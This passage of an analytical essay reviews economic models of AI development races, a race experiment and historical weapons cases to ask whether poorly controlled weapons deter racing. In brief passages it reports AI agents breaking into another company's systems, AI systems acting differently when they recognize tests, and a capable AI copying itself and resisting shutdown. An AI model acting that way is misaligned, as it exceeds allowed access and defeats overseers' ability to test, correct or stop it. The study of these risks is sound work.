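Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.2 for the leader and 0.8 for the laggard. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must cut its own to s − 0.4 to draw level. Winning at that level is worth s − 0.4 to the laggard, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. These are equal when s = 0.4/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose. At an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20 percent.

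The equilibrium changes if teams know less. The table gives the safety that two teams choose (never more than 1) and the chance of disaster at μ = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Safety, with two teams | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | μ/(2e) | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 58% |
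| Everyone's capability | leader chooses its lead divided by e | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

The danger ranges from 0 to 75 percent across the table, although the technology is the same throughout. Knowing that developers can only partly control their AI is therefore little help in predicting how dangerous a race will be.

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

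The race is more dangerous when teams know something about their capabilities than when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows nothing about its own strength has an average chance of winning, and each safety cut would ruin some of its possible wins. Once teams know more, those with the most to gain from cutting safety can tell who they are. These are weak teams if each team knows only its own capability, and closely matched teams if they all know each other's.

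Armstrong and colleagues thought that total ignorance roughly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption of total ignorance is harder to apply to companies whose released models anyone can test.

### Where hostility comes from

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model and points out that enmity can be high either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would be dangerous. The paper suggests that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, since the loser is only slightly worse off than the winner.

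The second source of enmity matters for AI because it depends on how powerful people expect the technology to be. Governments on good terms could still have high enmity in the model's sense if they believed that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone.

Enmity does more damage if either side's system can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Suppose that both sides' precautions count equally toward the overall risk, and that neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. At an enmity of 0.9, each state chooses about 45 percent less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions counted, because its caution slows only itself, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

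In the two-state model, a second dangerous system had the opposite effect and gave a state a reason to stay out of the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, states cannot stay out and can only decide how carefully to race, so that model may overstate the danger when a state can choose not to build.

The same paper considers the case where democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival.

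### When rivals can see each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker side some chance of winning. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 3, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20.

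When two states can see each other's capabilities, the danger depends on how far apart they are. Solving the game for an enmity of 0.9 gives the following chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Equal capability | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

States that find they are far apart can take more precautions. With a gap of 1, the leader takes every precaution and still usually wins. States that find they are level cut safety sharply, and they cut it more in a decisive race, where a little extra speed is likely to determine the winner.

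Revealing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. To find the overall effect, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all pairs of capabilities the states might have. They find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6.

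Private information is risky when luck matters, because a weak state cannot tell how far ahead its rival is. It cuts back on safety in the hope that the race is close, and sometimes wins by luck and deploys a badly made system. If it knew it was far behind, it would have less reason to cut back on safety.

Public information is risky mainly in close races, but there the danger falls quickly as luck becomes more important. Two equally capable states choose a safety of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving decisiveness doubles their safety until it reaches the maximum. States that know only their own capability increase their safety much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

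Armstrong and colleagues' result covers the extreme case in which luck has no effect. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high, and Emery-Xu and colleagues agree for decisive races. But the difference can be small. At the settings of Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

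Whether states should reveal their progress depends on how mature the technology is. Early on, when researchers don't know which approach will work, a small lead means little and states would do well to reveal what they have. When the technology is almost complete, revealing that two states are nearly level could be the most dangerous thing to do. A government has to judge which stage it is in, and announcements that success is near would push it toward secrecy and haste even if they were false.

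Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union kept its real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, by contrast, was public proof of a close rival. The United States failed to launch a satellite in December and put one into orbit the next month.

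Both examples show that information can change how hard states race. They are weaker evidence about danger, because building more missiles or launching earlier does not show how much safety the builders gave up.

These models also leave out agreements. Fudenberg and Koh found in their work on pacing that rivals trying to keep to a common pace need to see each other's progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that if firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each waits for the other to stop first and both go too far. A government might therefore want to hide how close it is to AGI but make any decision to pause as visible as possible.

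### Two rivals or many

Economic research on AI races has reached conflicting conclusions about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that more competitors do increase the danger. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

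They also find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, it can expect to lose because the risk of doom outweighs the prize, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Tan's suicide region follows the same reasoning.

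More computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of the critical size and more dangerous on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to work on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers, or a cautious public project that competes with the companies, could make the race safer in some circumstances.

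Polborn, one of the same economists, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the race is most dangerous with two competitors, and each additional one makes it safer.

Each player in that model decides how powerful a system to allow. Somewhere there is an unknown threshold, and a catastrophe follows if anyone's system crosses it. If nobody's does, stronger systems are more likely to win the prize. Suppose that the prize is worth only a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, that risk rises in proportion to power, and that a system 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins about 95 percent of the time. The best equilibrium then has the following chances of catastrophe:

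| Number of players | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 21% |

A single developer takes no risk because it wins the prize anyway, but two developers take an enormous risk for a prize that neither values very highly. With more developers, a small increase in power is less likely to put one ahead of all the others, so each gains less from recklessness. The result holds as long as no developer values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe.

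The models give different results because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if the team wins, so with ten teams, a team suffers from its own safety cuts only a tenth of the time. In Polborn's model, the most powerful system can cause a catastrophe whether or not its owner wins, so a player faces the full harm from its own carelessness however many rivals it has.

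Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for AI companies that all run powerful systems at once. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won anything. But he also assumes that the threshold is the same for everyone, so ten equally powerful systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail in its own way, every additional company would add another chance of disaster, and this added risk could easily outweigh the extra restraint.

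All the players in Polborn's model end up at the same level of power, and the player that values winning most determines how low that level can be. If that player would go higher, the others have to follow. One reckless company entering the race can therefore end everyone's restraint, while replacing a cautious company with another cautious one changes nothing.

### How much of the motive comes from the prize?

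A company may hurry because it wants profits sooner, because others bear part of the risk, or because it wants to beat its competitors. Gan, whose model of three competing labs gave an 18-month race, estimates how much each reason contributes.

He asks how much safer another month of waiting would have to make the world before a lab would accept the delay. In the main scenario, the month would have to cut the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points (for small numbers, hazard is close to a probability). That figure has three parts:

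- 0.25 points because later profits are worth less than earlier ones
- 0.50 points because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
- 7.5 points because a lab that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize

If a common rule bound all three labs, a month's delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 0.25 points. This is because somebody still wins the prize if all the labs slow down together, and the labs jointly bear all the danger to the industry.

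The three parts don't translate directly into shares of the risk. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the labs race and 6 percent under the common rule, a difference of 69 points. Removing the contest, so that winning the prize no longer depended on speed, would lower the chance to 12 percent and close 91 percent of the difference. But if each lab first had to count all the danger it caused, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest as well would close the remaining 39 percent of the difference. Each motive strengthens the other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risk for the same prize. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65 percent of the difference.

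The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, which guaranteed that the contest would be strong in the model if the other motives were weak. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Neither figure measures the real industry. The more dependable finding is that impatience and indifference to other people's losses could not, by themselves, produce a race this fast in the model.

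Gan's race becomes more dangerous with more labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 with three and 81 with four or five. Gan assumes here that another lab adds to the industry's danger only if the labs change their behavior, so the increase comes entirely from the incentive to hurry. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, like Polborn's players, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

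If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but that drop is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if every lab followed it.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The signers promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. If the accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing that it devotes to safety from 5 percent to 25, the labs would respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

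Sharing discoveries would remove the contest more directly. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Revealing only how capable a system is would help a rival decide whether to hurry, but wouldn't help it catch up. Gan notes that labs publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign competitors. Opening American research could therefore slow a race between American companies while helping a rival state.

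### Leaders and laggards

The models also differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a large lead allows the leader to be careful when capabilities are public. But Stafford and colleagues find that a larger gap can make a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses can tempt the laggard to race.

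The result depends heavily on whether a laggard can catch up by cutting safety. If the best performer always wins, cutting safety doesn't help a laggard whose gap is too large to close that way. If the laggard has some chance of winning by luck, it may cut safety anyway.

Calculations for Emery-Xu and colleagues' model show both effects at once. With a gap of 1, a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses full safety while the laggard chooses only about 0.3. The laggard wins about 15 percent of the time, and its system then usually causes a disaster, which accounts for the entire 10 percent risk in this race. Since the leader's own precautions are already complete, a leader that wants to reduce the risk should focus on giving the laggard more reason to avoid a disaster.

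The July 2026 experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a technology race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. They paired the participants and asked each to play a company in the race.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between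 groups.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, whose members took more risks than the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

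The payoffs may partly explain why even a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize instead of half of it, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

An opponent's behavior made more difference than the level of risk. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This result held in every version of the analysis.

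The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that did not separate these situations found no clear effect of position.

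The researchers did not plan either of these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results do not prove cause and effect. Someone who likes taking risks, for example, will tend both to get ahead and to keep choosing Unsafe. The participants also came from a narrow range of countries, with 44 percent from South Africa.

The experiment's largest limitation for the question of AI control is that a setback ruined only the player who had taken the risk. In a race toward a shared disaster, playing Safe would not protect anyone from a reckless opponent. That might make people give up on safety sooner, or it might make them more anxious to avoid provoking each other. The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it did not test whether fear of a common catastrophe would stop it from spreading.

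### The conditions compared

Intensity in this table includes giving up safety for speed.

| Condition | Intensity | Danger | Model or experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are more hostile | rises | rises | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Rivals learn that they are level | rises | rises | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Rivals learn that they are far apart | falls, especially for the leader | falls | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
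| A bitter enemy is far behind | can rise | can rise | Stafford and colleagues |
| A small lead is more likely to decide the race | usually rises | usually rises | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| More rivals, and only the winner's carelessness counts | usually rises | usually rises | Armstrong and colleagues |
| More firms share the same resources | rises | rises | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| More than two rivals, and the most powerful system sets the risk | falls | falls | Polborn |
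| The prize no longer depends on speed | falls | falls | Gan |
| One of three labs slows down alone | falls somewhat | falls about a quarter as much as under a common rule | Gan |
| A rival has just taken a risk | rises | not tested, because the risk was private | *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* |
| A player falls behind | rises in some analyses | not tested, because the risk was private | *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* |

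## What do earlier weapons show about control and racing?

States have pursued some weapons they could barely control and given up others, so history is a rough test of the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, states should have competed little over weapons they could not control, and better control should have led to more competition or more use.

### Biological weapons

Germs are hard to control because the wind scatters them, and contagious ones keep spreading after the attack. In 1942 the Japanese army spread cholera and other diseases in eastern China, and some of its own troops then moved into the contaminated area. A captured Japanese soldier told American interrogators that more than 1,700 of these troops had died.

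The United States started its own biological weapons program during World War II and kept it for 26 years. In October 1969 the staff of President Nixon's National Security Council summarized a review of the program. They called biological agents relatively unreliable, and also "relatively uncontrollable" because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. They concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". The next month Nixon renounced germ warfare, citing its "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

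The same review covered chemical weapons. Nerve gas acts quickly, and an army must deliver a lot of it to cover a target, so it is better suited to a battlefield. The formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and to retaliate if deterrence failed. American officials kept the more controllable weapon and gave up the less controllable one, as the conjecture predicts.

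But they had other reasons too. Germs take days to make people ill, so retaliation with them would come too late to matter, and germ weapons would add little to an all-out nuclear exchange. Public criticism of the program had grown during the Vietnam War, according to the National Security Archive, and the biologist Matthew Meselson had sent the White House studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Germ weapons are also cheap, and almost any industrial country could make them, so a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had good reason to discourage them.

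By contrast, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention banning such weapons (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated program of its kind.

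Soviet officials knew that germs could escape, but they continued their biological weapons program after each of three fatal accidents. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a researcher who unknowingly infected himself with plague in the late 1930s, traveled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved his institute to an island. In the early 1970s smallpox virus drifted from an open-air test to a research ship, and an infected scientist carried it back to port, where several people died. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The plant closed, and its work moved to Kazakhstan.

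Better control does not explain the expansion either. By the late 1960s the program had stagnated, and the military considered closing it because many officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering revived it by raising hopes of germs that were deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics. A hardier germ is a more reliable weapon because more of it survives the journey to the target, but it is also harder to contain.

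The Soviet Union may have tolerated this because it expected others to suffer most of the harm. Zilinskas suggests that smallpox and plague would have suited an attack on North America after a nuclear exchange. An ocean would have separated Soviet citizens from the outbreak, and nearly all of them had been vaccinated against smallpox. He thinks something like Marburg virus, which spreads much less easily between people, would have made more sense against neighboring China. This is informed guesswork, since the scientists he interviewed had no access to war plans. Leitenberg notes that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska.

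Other explanations for the expansion have little to do with control. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's, and knew the armed forces would pay for it. The convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat in secret. Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. Zilinskas reports that the KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons. American agencies had for a time encouraged this belief by sending false messages about a secret program through a double agent, though Leitenberg concludes that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision.

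In the two-state model, a state that thinks its rival is already racing will join at almost any level of control. If Soviet leaders believed what the KGB told their scientists, they may have joined a race that the United States had already left.

### Poison gas

Gas is a better test of what happens when control improves, because armies changed the way they delivered it several times in four years.

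Germany first tried artillery shells containing irritants, firing them in October 1914 at British and Indian troops, who did not notice, according to Jones's *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. Tear-gas shells fired at the Russians in January 1915 also failed. On April 22 German soldiers at Ypres instead opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied lines. 1914-1918-Online's *Gas Warfare* describes this as the first successful gas attack of the war. The Germans could not aim the cloud as they could a shell, but it contained enough gas to work.

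Britain had condemned the German use of gas, the National Army Museum notes, but used chlorine itself at Loos in September 1915. The plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons, enough to overwhelm the primitive German masks. The wind was weak and uncertain on the morning of the attack. On one part of the front, an officer in charge of the gas refused to release it, but his superiors ordered him to go ahead. Some of the gas blew back into the British trenches. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts British gas casualties at 2,632, of whom seven died.

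The British went ahead partly because they were short of artillery shells and needed something to help the infantry. They could also risk using such an unreliable weapon again because a failure put soldiers out of action but killed few of them and did not threaten the army as a whole.

Armies soon found ways to put gas where they wanted it. In 1916 the British introduced the Livens projector, a simple tube that threw a drum of gas up to about a mile. Crews buried the tubes in rows and fired them together. 1914-1918-Online reports that artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas used in the war. Gunners preferred howitzers, whose shells fell steeply into trenches and dugouts, according to the Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*.

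Gas use grew rapidly. Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical warfare officer, estimated in 1937 that armies used about 4,000 tons in 1915 and 65,000 tons in 1918, out of a wartime total of about 124,000. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 percent of the military dead.

This fits the prediction that better control brings more use, but armies were firing more of everything by 1918, and chemical factories had had three years to expand. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, also gave armies a new reason to use chemicals. Armies could not fully control it even with shells, because it could linger on the ground for days and keep out the attacker as well as the defender. In 1918 the Germans used it to drench areas they did not plan to cross.

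Armies had better gas weapons in the Second World War than in the First but did not use them against each other on the main European battlefields. Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, but neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Britain could, and Churchill publicly threatened to in 1942 if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Hitler's advisers also wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents of their own.

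In the same war, the United States shipped mustard gas to Italy in case it needed to retaliate. A German air raid on the port of Bari in December 1943 sank the ship carrying the gas, which killed more than 80 Allied servicemen. The Allies kept the accident secret, and neither side began using gas.

Better control therefore did not lead to more use when both sides could retaliate. It may have encouraged both sides to stockpile gas, since a threat to retaliate requires a weapon that works. Gas was also awkward for fast-moving armies, which would have had to advance in masks and protective clothing through ground they had contaminated.

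### Nuclear weapons

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. Hans Bethe soon found errors in Teller's calculation. According to Stafford and colleagues, the physicists were still worried when they went ahead with the first test in July 1945.

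Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later said they would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe denied that anyone had set such a limit. In the two-state model, that limit would mean they considered igniting the atmosphere about 330,000 times as bad as victory was good. Whether or not they had set a limit, they tested the bomb because they thought the danger was negligible, so the decision does not show whether a state would race for a weapon it believed to be uncontrollable.

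Manhattan Project physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a later calculation was badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test in July 1945. By then the government wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. A race can therefore continue after the original rival has dropped out.

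Once armies had nuclear weapons, the harder problem was stopping their own people from using them without permission. President Eisenhower secretly authorized commanders in Europe to use them if Soviet forces invaded, in case the commanders could not reach him. He knew this raised the risk of what he called "something foolish down the chain of command". Around 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry.

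In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, to be installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew could not arm a locked weapon without a code. Some officers feared that the codes would not arrive in a war. Stafford and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off between safety and performance. The Navy kept such locks off its missile submarines until the 1990s.

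The number of American warheads in Europe grew from roughly 3,000 in 1960 to about 7,000 by the end of the decade. Locks on the warheads may have contributed to this growth by answering Congress's objections to sharing weapons with allies. But the growth began before the locks arrived, and NATO wanted more weapons anyway, so the figures do not show that better control caused the increase.

The evidence that poor control reduced deployment is somewhat better. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice. The United States stopped its routine patrols by nuclear-armed bombers almost immediately. After a similar crash in Spain two years earlier, it had only cut them back. But by 1968 long-range missiles had made the patrols less necessary, and so easier to give up.

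### Naval mines

A contact mine explodes against any ship that touches it, including neutral ships and those of the navy that laid it. An anchored mine stays where the navy put it, but one that breaks loose can drift for months. China told the Hague conference of 1907 that mines left over from the war between Russia and Japan had killed 500 to 600 of its citizens, although China had taken no part in that war.

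The conference required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Mines without anchors had to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Governments accepted these rules fairly easily, since a drifting mine endangered their own ships too and they lost little military advantage by adding a mechanism to disarm it.

Navies kept using mines, though. They laid well over 200,000 in the First World War, and many of these remained dangerous after breaking loose. Mines were useful because a navy only had to control where they lay and could warn its own captains to keep away. Fear of a minefield could be enough to close a harbor.

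Early British mines often failed to explode. Britain copied a more reliable German design in 1917 and then laid mines in much larger numbers. This is some evidence that better control increases use, although German submarines had also given Britain a more urgent reason to lay mines.

### Cyberweapons

On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wiped computers but was disguised as ransomware. They hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a network, it stole passwords and copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions. It had no remote switch that could stop it everywhere.

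NotPetya soon reached companies with offices in Ukraine and spread through their networks to the rest of the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack.

The program used a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had leaked that April. Stafford and colleagues mention such thefts as an example of how a government can create new dangers for its own citizens by building a weapon.

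Russia may not have intended NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine, or it may have wanted to frighten foreign companies away from the country. If the damage was intentional, NotPetya was less out of control than it seemed. The attackers clearly made less effort to limit the damage than the designers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers but attacked only those connected to a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it was set to stop spreading after a certain date.

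Governments did not give up cyberweapons after NotPetya. Russia used several data-wiping programs against Ukraine in 2022. Most of them spread less beyond their targets than NotPetya had, but an attack on a satellite internet service also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Russia may have used cyberweapons more because it had learned to control them better, but its invasion of Ukraine that year could also explain the increase. States keep most cyber operations secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how many attacks a government called off because it feared they would spread.

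### Control compared with other reasons for restraint

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) survey more than a century of attempts to limit weapons. They argue that states want limits when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. Whether the limits work depends on how clear they are, whether states can keep to them and check on each other, and how many states have to agree.

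They conclude that arms control most often succeeds "for weapons that are not especially valuable". Their main example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, but states have kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because they are uniquely useful politically.

This could explain the American decision of 1969 without giving control a separate role. But the staff of the National Security Council considered germs of little use partly because they were hard to control, so control and usefulness aren't really competing explanations in that case. In other cases, a weapon had one without the other. Gas at Loos was poorly controlled but still useful, whereas an accurate gas shell in 1944 was of little use against an enemy who could fire one back.

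Fear of retaliation probably explains more of the restraint in these cases than lack of control does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own. Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the 1925 ban on using gas on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

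Poor control can also destroy an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Both governments had an interest in keeping the agreement, but neither had forces reliable enough to do so. Better control could therefore have made restraint last longer, which is the opposite of its effect in the two-state model.

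Good control of a weapon does not always produce a race, either. A soldier can aim a blinding laser precisely, yet states banned such lasers in 1995, before armies relied on them, and the ban has held. Blinding lasers do little that an ordinary rifle cannot, and most people find blinding someone abhorrent.

Norms can also weaken when a weapon becomes more valuable. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a success. Since they wrote that, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion, even though landmines have become no easier to control.

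Verification matters most in the Soviet case. The British draft of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention included inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them. Without inspections, a state that considered germ weapons useful could break the treaty with little to fear. Signing also required little sacrifice from states that saw no use for the weapons.

The table applies both predictions to each case.

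| Case | Poor control discourages competition or use | Better control increases competition or use |
|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | supports, but only after 26 years and with other causes | cannot test, because control did not clearly improve |
| Soviet biological weapons | contradicts | cannot test, because genetic engineering promised stronger germs, not safer ones |
| Gas, 1915–1918 | contradicts, since both sides used clouds they could not steer | supports, though industrial output also grew |
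| Gas, 1939–1945 | cannot test, because armies could aim it fairly well | contradicts for use, cannot test for stockpiles |
| First nuclear test | cannot test, because the physicists thought the risk was negligible | cannot test |
| Nuclear locks and bomber patrols | weakly supports, since patrols ended after a crash | cannot test, because warhead numbers were already rising |
| Naval mines | contradicts for mines in general, weakly supports for drifting ones | weakly supports, from British use after 1917 |
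| NotPetya and other cyberweapons | contradicts | cannot test, because of secrecy and the war in Ukraine |

In the cases that contradict the claim that states avoid any weapon they cannot control, states put up with poor control when a failure did them little harm. Britain could survive the gas that blew back at Loos, neutral sailors bore much of the danger from drifting mines, and foreign companies paid for most of the damage from NotPetya. These cases count against the claim, but they do not show that states would accept a weapon likely to ruin them too. Igniting the atmosphere would have ruined everyone, and the physicists went ahead only after deciding that it would almost certainly not happen.

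### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these weapons had goals of its own. Gas blew back at Loos because of the wind, and gas does not behave differently because it is being tested. Engineers could therefore trust much of what they learned from failures. AI developers can trust their tests less, because some AI systems behave differently when they recognize a test. Germs and self-copying programs come closest to acting on their own, because they spread without orders, and germs can evolve resistance to drugs. But neither can plan how to evade the people trying to contain it.

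Failures of older weapons also tended to end on their own. Chlorine disperses, and biological agents decay so quickly that the United States had to replace part of its stock every year. But a capable AI system could copy itself, repair its losses and resist attempts to shut it down. Experience with gas and mines may therefore make poor control look more tolerable than it would be for AI.

Most of these weapons also had little civilian market. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and vaccine makers use some of the same equipment as weapons laboratories, but nobody could build a large business by selling mustard gas or weaponized anthrax. Nixon could end the American germ program by ordering government laboratories to stop. AI comes mainly from private companies with customers, and they would keep developing it even if no army wanted it. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military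 AI to 19th-century states trying to ban industrialization from war. They think limits on particular uses are more realistic.

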